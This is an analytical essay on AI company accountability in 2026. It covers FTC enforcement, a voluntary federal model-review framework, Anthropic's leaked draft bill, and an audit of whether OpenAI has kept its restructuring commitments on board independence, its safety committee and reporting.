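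Privacy policies are the closest precedent for safety policies, since companies write both themselves. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the order made the large penalty possible. Breaking a safety policy could also lead to an order, which the company couldn't edit the way it can edit its own policy.

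Only the government can sue under the FTC Act, but state consumer laws sometimes let individuals sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which a state can punish if it is false. Under that ruling, a company's statements about its conduct can be grounds for a lawsuit even when they aren't about its products. Nike later settled. In 2004, California voters limited these private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. A paying ChatGPT subscriber might meet that test, but a member of the public worried about catastrophic risk would not.

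The FTC is now using these powers on AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas reportedly seek documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those records would let the agency compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation, so it doesn't show that either company has broken the law.

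### A voluntary federal framework

A measure that sounds binding can also impose no obligation on companies. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and under its text a company could decline and release its model anyway.

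On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

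Two episodes are limited evidence, and a true licensing law would set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. But on this analysis, the government can pressure a company without a duty in the order itself if it can use export controls when it dislikes the company's release. Someone who checked only the order would correctly find no duty in it but would get a misleading picture of the company's position. The rest of the check is difficult because, as The Information reported in November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

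OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published within days of the order, proposes replacing the state laws with a national framework based on them. An analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology calls this "reverse federalism", because it would turn SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. This could strengthen or weaken the present rules, depending on whether Congress kept companies' duty to comply with their own frameworks and whether state attorneys general could still sue.

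### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had campaigned publicly for binding rules on AI, so many people expected its own bill to be strict. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They had several objections:

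- Outside evaluators would not need a license, so the bill would not ensure that they were competent or independent.
- The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The bill would override some state laws.

The requirement that the danger be imminent is the hardest in the draft to meet. The danger from a model that helps people build weapons might take a year to appear, and by the time it was imminent the model would already be on the market. The requirement to go to court is easier to defend. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without first having to convince a judge, so the company has good reason to want one involved, and the clause protects Anthropic as much as it limits it.

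Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording will determine whether California could still penalize Anthropic for breaking its own published framework.

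## Whether conduct has followed the text

Fines and lawsuits deter a company only if somebody can find out whether it kept its commitments. OpenAI's restructuring agreements are good agreements to check because their terms are public and a full year has passed since OpenAI signed them. Two groups of critics have compared those terms with what OpenAI did.

Not For Private Gain published the more thorough comparison in September 2026. Its five signatories are Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They are not neutral, because Encode asked a federal court in December 2024 to let it file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain spent much of 2025 urging the attorneys general to stop OpenAI's plans. The signatories still call the outcome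 "a major loss for the public", although they prefer it to OpenAI's first proposal.

That history is a reason to read their criticisms carefully and give some weight to their concessions. They had a strong motive to find a breach, yet they marked no provision as plainly noncompliant.

### The ratings

The auditors left out standard contract terms and rated 20 provisions from public information, about ten months after the restructuring closed.

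| Rating | Number | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; the Foundation's Class N stock; the mission; publishing the OpenAI Charter; the Safety and Security Committee's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Duties of the Foundation's directors; charitable assets; the six approvals; the committee's place in the Foundation and its approval right; its chair's access to PBC meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notice; directors' training |
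| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent PBC directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and three board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

Outsiders could therefore confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the provisions. Four of the five "compliant" ratings are for things that stayed the same. OpenAI is still in San Francisco, the Foundation still holds its special stock, the mission is unchanged and the Charter is still online. The fifth, on the committee's power, is based on something people did.

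### Why "presumed" is the largest group

The auditors presumed compliance where they found no public sign of a breach. The provisions require OpenAI to publish only the Charter and an annual report, so most of the conduct they govern is private.

The presumption of compliance is stronger when a breach would be visible. OpenAI could hardly sell the company without anyone noticing, and anyone can request its charter from the state of Delaware. The auditors found no charter amendments since the restructuring, which is decent evidence that OpenAI has respected the approval and notice rules. But if the directors had skipped their annual training, nobody outside would know, so "presumed compliant" means little more than "unknown" for that requirement.

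For each of the eight provisions, a document exists or should exist that would replace the presumption with a finding:

| Provision | What would settle it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the Foundation's directors | Board minutes, and whether the board has its own lawyers | The Foundation |
| Charitable assets | Accounts and tax returns | The public, after a delay |
| The six approvals | The Foundation's written approvals, or a statement that there were none | The Foundation |
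| The committee's approval right | The contract with the PBC and the board resolution of September 2024 | OpenAI; California has the contract |
| The chair's access to PBC meetings | Attendance records and the papers the chair received | The PBC |
| Meetings with the attorneys general | A list of dates | Both sides |
| Advance notice | The notices, or a statement that there were none | Both sides |
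| Directors' training | Attendance records and course materials | The PBC |

California's attorney general could settle three of these alone. His office attends the meetings, would receive any notices and is entitled to a copy of the contract. A one-page statement confirming those facts would reveal nothing about OpenAI's technology.

The evidence on charitable assets has improved since the audit. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's 2025 tax filing. The filing confirms that the Foundation held the assets at year-end and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. That is a tiny share of $167 billion, but the Foundation started the year with only about $14 million on hand.

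The OpenAI Foundation's plans for 2026 are a better test. In March it said it would spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of a stake that the auditors valued at about $190 billion. Private foundations must generally pay out 5% a year, which would be $9.5 billion. That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and unlisted shares are hard to sell. The agreements set no minimum either, so slow giving does not breach them.

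The auditors also worry about how the Foundation might lose its assets. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, without specifying which shareholders would supply OpenAI's. If the Foundation supplied all of it, the Foundation would lose more than a fifth of its holding and the other investors would lose nothing. That would be a far more serious question for the attorneys general than the pace of the Foundation's grants.

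### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The most important evidence of the year came from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. Until then, outsiders knew that the committee could intervene but not whether it ever had. The agreements allow the committee to intervene but do not oblige it to, so the testimony goes further than a "compliant" rating required.

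Three details affect how much the delays prove. Kolter's quoted words give no dates, and the committee existed before the agreements, so one or both delays may have happened under the old structure. The length of the delays is also unknown. Four days would barely affect the company, while three months could set it back a product cycle. Finally, Kolter described requests, whereas the agreements let the committee require safeguards. If executives agreed at once, they may have respected the committee or already wanted to wait. Nobody has reported a case in which they objected and the committee overruled them.

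After OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident in July 2026, it gave the committee oversight of the investigation. The auditors want to know whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs and what it did about them. They also ask whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would show whether OpenAI counts the contract, one of the hardest cases to classify, among "safety and security issues".

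The committee consists of part-time directors, and the auditors found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. According to the auditors, the announced hires support its grantmaking and general operations. For example, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the grant program on resilience to AI. The Foundation still had no chief executive by September.

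Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The auditors object that this leaves out the nonprofit's job of supervising the PBC. The answer is less damaging than it sounds because the question was about research, which the nonprofit was never meant to do. But it is still an odd way for the supervising board's chair to describe the nonprofit.

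The auditors rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on paragraph 13 of the memorandum, which obliges the PBC to give the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs. Nobody has published whether the Foundation asked the PBC for staff to support the committee and was refused. If so, the PBC has probably broken its promise. If the Foundation never asked, the better complaint is that its directors neglected their own duty to the mission under paragraph 5. The services agreement between the two organizations and a list of the Foundation's requests would show which happened.

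The same rating for the mission-only rule is harder to defend. The rule is in the PBC's charter, as the agreements require, and the auditors' doubts rest on safety incidents over the past year. An incident can show that a company was careless, but not that its directors considered profit in a safety decision, so "To be determined" would have been a fairer label.

### Independent by whose standard

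The third "potentially noncompliant" rating concerns the promise that most PBC directors will be independent. Sam Altman is the only executive on the board, which had nine members at the time of the audit, so on a narrow definition eight of the nine are independent. But the auditors list commercial ties for five of those eight:

- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models.
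- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run the banks Nubank and BNY, both of which buy OpenAI's services.

If all five ties were disqualifying, only three of the nine directors would be independent and OpenAI would be in breach. To reach the required five, the PBC's board has to accept at least two of the directors with these ties as independent, and paragraph 15 leaves that judgment to the board. OpenAI has not announced which directors it counts as independent or what standard it applies.

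The five cases vary in strength. For comparison, the New York Stock Exchange does not treat a director as independent if the director's employer recently paid the listed company more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is higher, in a single year. BNY, a large bank, could spend hundreds of millions of dollars with OpenAI before reaching that limit, while a much smaller company such as Quora would reach it with less spending.

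Even if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, paragraph 15 might still be the only thing that obliges it to have an independent majority on its board. Exchanges require a majority of independent directors, but they let a company opt out of that requirement if a single holder has most of the votes for directors, as the Foundation does.

The OpenAI Report Card, which campaigners published in October 2026, adds a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras to the list of ties. OpenAI made the contract about two months after signing the agreements, and Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The agreements do not ban such deals, but they require OpenAI to have conflict of interest policies. OpenAI has not disclosed those policies in detail,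 so a record of who voted on the Cerebras contract, and whether directors with a financial interest left the room, would be the useful evidence. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before any listing.

### A second director from outside the company

When the auditors finished their report, OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Vélez and Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards. On September 9, 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. His appointment fulfilled paragraph 14, so the rating should now be "compliant".

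The Report Card calls this the "bare minimum" done "at the last minute" and suggests it may have been a public relations move. The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, so "last minute" is unfair, and a company's motive for keeping a promise doesn't affect whether it kept it. The Report Card's criticism of the numbers is stronger. Christiano took a new seat, so nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still run the PBC and can outvote the two who don't.

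The appointment may matter more for the committee than for these votes. It gives the Foundation a second director with technical knowledge and no duty to the PBC's stockholders. Paragraph 14 doesn't require him to join the committee, so the committee's membership list is the next thing to check.

### The first annual report

The PBC does not appear to have published its first annual public report under paragraph 17 by early December 2026, more than five weeks after the anniversary of the restructuring.

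Whether OpenAI's first report is late depends on what "annually" means. The natural reading is that the report was due within twelve months, by late October. OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once in each calendar year, which would give it until December 31, or that a report on a year can only follow the end of that year. The second argument would allow a report in early 2027 but would be harder to defend if the delay continued. Anthropic, which has no agreement with an attorney general, has already published its report for 2026.

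The PBC's board will also decide what the report contains, as Claims Journal (2026) points out. The auditors expect OpenAI to write at length about the Foundation's grants, which are its most visible good works. They have asked it to cover eight other topics, and some of these would be hard to fill with generalities:

- when the committee delayed or halted a model, and why;
- how much money and how many people support the committee;
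- the contract language that defines its approval right;
- how OpenAI told the committee about safety incidents;
- which directors count as independent, and by what standard;
- whether the Foundation's powers and the committee's rights will survive a listing.

They particularly want figures, because a reader can compare them with next year's. A report that describes the committee's work as "robust" without giving any dates or numbers would satisfy paragraph 17 but leave almost every open rating unchanged.

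### A harsher report card

The OpenAI Report Card also comes from campaigners who had already taken a position. In May 2026 they wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They now write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this arrangement. They grade OpenAI against the purpose of the agreements, so the company can meet a term and still get a poor grade.

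| Subject | Not For Private Gain, September 2026 | OpenAI Report Card, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Compliant; no change since the restructuring | OpenAI removed safety from it |
| Second nonprofit-only director | Not yet appointed | Met the minimum, but not the intent |
| Resources for the committee | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful |
| Dissolved safety teams | Not rated | Part of the case for a poor grade |

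The disagreement about the mission comes from two different documents. The Report Card relies on Gioino (2026), who reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. That statement comes from the nonprofit's tax returns, while paragraph 3 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) refers to its certificate of incorporation, so the auditors are right that OpenAI has complied. The removal may still be a fair sign of what the company chooses to emphasize.

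The two assessments' agreement about the committee's resources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Report Card cites Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement and so repeats that group's concern.

The claim about safety teams needs the most care. The Report Card's summary says OpenAI has dissolved four of them since the restructuring, but its longer text spreads the closures over roughly two years, starting with the Superalignment team in May 2024, well before the agreements existed. The last closure, of the Preparedness team, is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintains that it still exists. No provision requires the PBC to keep a particular team, so even a confirmed closure would matter mainly as evidence about how OpenAI makes safety decisions.

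### Replies from OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI does not appear to have answered either assessment directly. Its general position dates from the closing of the restructuring, when Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the changes made after talks with the attorneys general had left OpenAI and the public better off. Taylor was judging the terms before there was any conduct to compare with them.

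The four outside assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may learn whether a safeguard works. But their announced tasks do not include checking the restructuring agreements, so their reports are unlikely to show whether the committee has staff or how directors vote.

Delaware News (2025) said the commitments that Attorney General Kathleen Jennings secured would ensure the "ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's public safety mission throughout OpenAI. Neither her office nor Bonta's has published its own assessment of whether they did. The Report Card notes that Bonta's office announced in September 2026 that it was investigating the July incident. This is the first public sign of enforcement since the agreements took effect.

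The regulators' silence on the other provisions is hard to interpret. They meet OpenAI in private and may have corrected problems there, found none, or not looked for any. Regulators often keep quiet about companies they supervise so that the companies speak freely. But confirming that the scheduled meetings took place would be a start, and it would not discourage anyone from speaking.

### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

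The auditors checked one company against one set of terms. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined more broadly whether a company's legal form affects what it does, in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in legal form, but each claims to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Lévesque concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

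AI costs so much to develop that developers have to satisfy the people who fund them, whatever their charters contain. Lévesque cites figures showing that OpenAI lost about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, and that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Several rollbacks fit this conclusion. OpenAI removed its cap on profits after SoftBank made funding conditional on the change. Google dropped its list of forbidden AI applications and won a Pentagon contract five months later. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but that case fits less well. Anthropic loses about four cents per dollar of revenue, so it depends far less on investors' patience than OpenAI did in 2024, and it cited competition as the reason for the change. Pressure from rivals may explain more than the need to raise money, and that pressure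 would remain if the companies became profitable.

Lévesque's wording is also very strong. A claim about "any" tension fails if there is one real exception, and there are several candidates:

| Costly choice | Who started it | What a skeptic could answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays two models | The Safety and Security Committee | The delays may have been short |
| OpenAI pauses some training and testing of its Astra models, August 2026 | OpenAI, citing its safety rules | It restarted its largest training run on August 28 |
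| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Regulators were already watching |
| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, February 2026 | Anthropic's executives | The stand may have helped it recruit staff |
| Google gives up a Pentagon contract, 2018 | Google's employees | Google later dropped the pledge that followed |

The GPT-6.1 decision is the best documented of OpenAI's three. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) attributes it to concerns that the company's own researchers raised. Accounts differ on how much OpenAI gave up. The AP reported a delay, while the headline of Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) described a cancellation. The difference affects the cost, because a company that skips one version and sells the next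 a few weeks later loses a few weeks of revenue and perhaps a little prestige.

All these answers share the weakness that a determined skeptic can always find a financial motive, because almost any careful act can help a company's reputation. If every delay counts as good business, no evidence could disprove the claim that companies follow their financial interest, which makes the claim uninformative. A fair test has to fix in advance what would count as an exception. One possible exception is a choice that costs investors money over the period they care about, made when the company could have done otherwise without being caught. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes closest, since the government had threatened the penalties beforehand and then imposed them.

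The list is also a poor guide to how often companies make such choices, because they announce the models they hold back but rarely the ones they release over objections. Lévesque's conclusion would be easier to defend with "usually" in place of "any", but even that would require counting the companies' decisions, which nobody outside them can do.

### Structure or leadership

If the exceptions are real, they could be the work of the nonprofit, the committee and the trust, or of particular people who would have made the same choices in an ordinary corporation. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council, six days before AP's report on GPT-6.1, that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable. Having just promised to slow down, he might have delayed a model without a committee telling him to.

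The effect of governance rules is easiest to see when a company's leaders want one outcome and the rules produce another. OpenAI has had one public conflict of this kind, in November 2023, and the leaders prevailed within five days. The committee's delays aren't an example, because they met no pushback. Rules can also affect conduct without open conflict, since executives who expect the committee to refuse an untested model will finish the tests before asking for approval, leaving no refusal to observe.

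Comparing the three companies can't settle this, because their leaders, products and finances differ along with their legal forms. Cautious founders are also more likely to create a trust in the first place, so a company's caution may come from its founders rather than its trust. Google is a useful baseline because it has no trust or nonprofit. If it held back models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic when the risks were similar, the special structures would seem to add little. But the public knows about the committee's two formal requests only because Musk took OpenAI to court and Kolter had to testify. Nobody has questioned Google's executives in the same way, so a shorter list of known delays there wouldn't show that Google held back models less often.

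Changes within one company are more informative. Altman led OpenAI both before and after the October 2025 restructuring, which weakened the nonprofit's role. If OpenAI had become quicker to release doubtful models afterward, that would suggest the change in structure was the cause, although its models and the political climate also changed a great deal that year. Neither company has yet had new leaders under old rules. Anthropic will if enough founders leave for their controlling share to lapse, which would show how the trust's directors act without them.

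The quickest way to tell whether the committee constrains the executives is to look at individual release decisions. For each release, three facts would be enough: what the executives recommended before the committee met, what the committee decided, and how long the release was delayed. If the committee delayed models the executives had wanted to ship, that would be strong evidence that the structure works. If the executives had already recommended every delay, they would deserve most of the credit, and the public would have reason to worry about their successors. OpenAI could publish all three facts in its first annual report without disclosing anything about how its models work.
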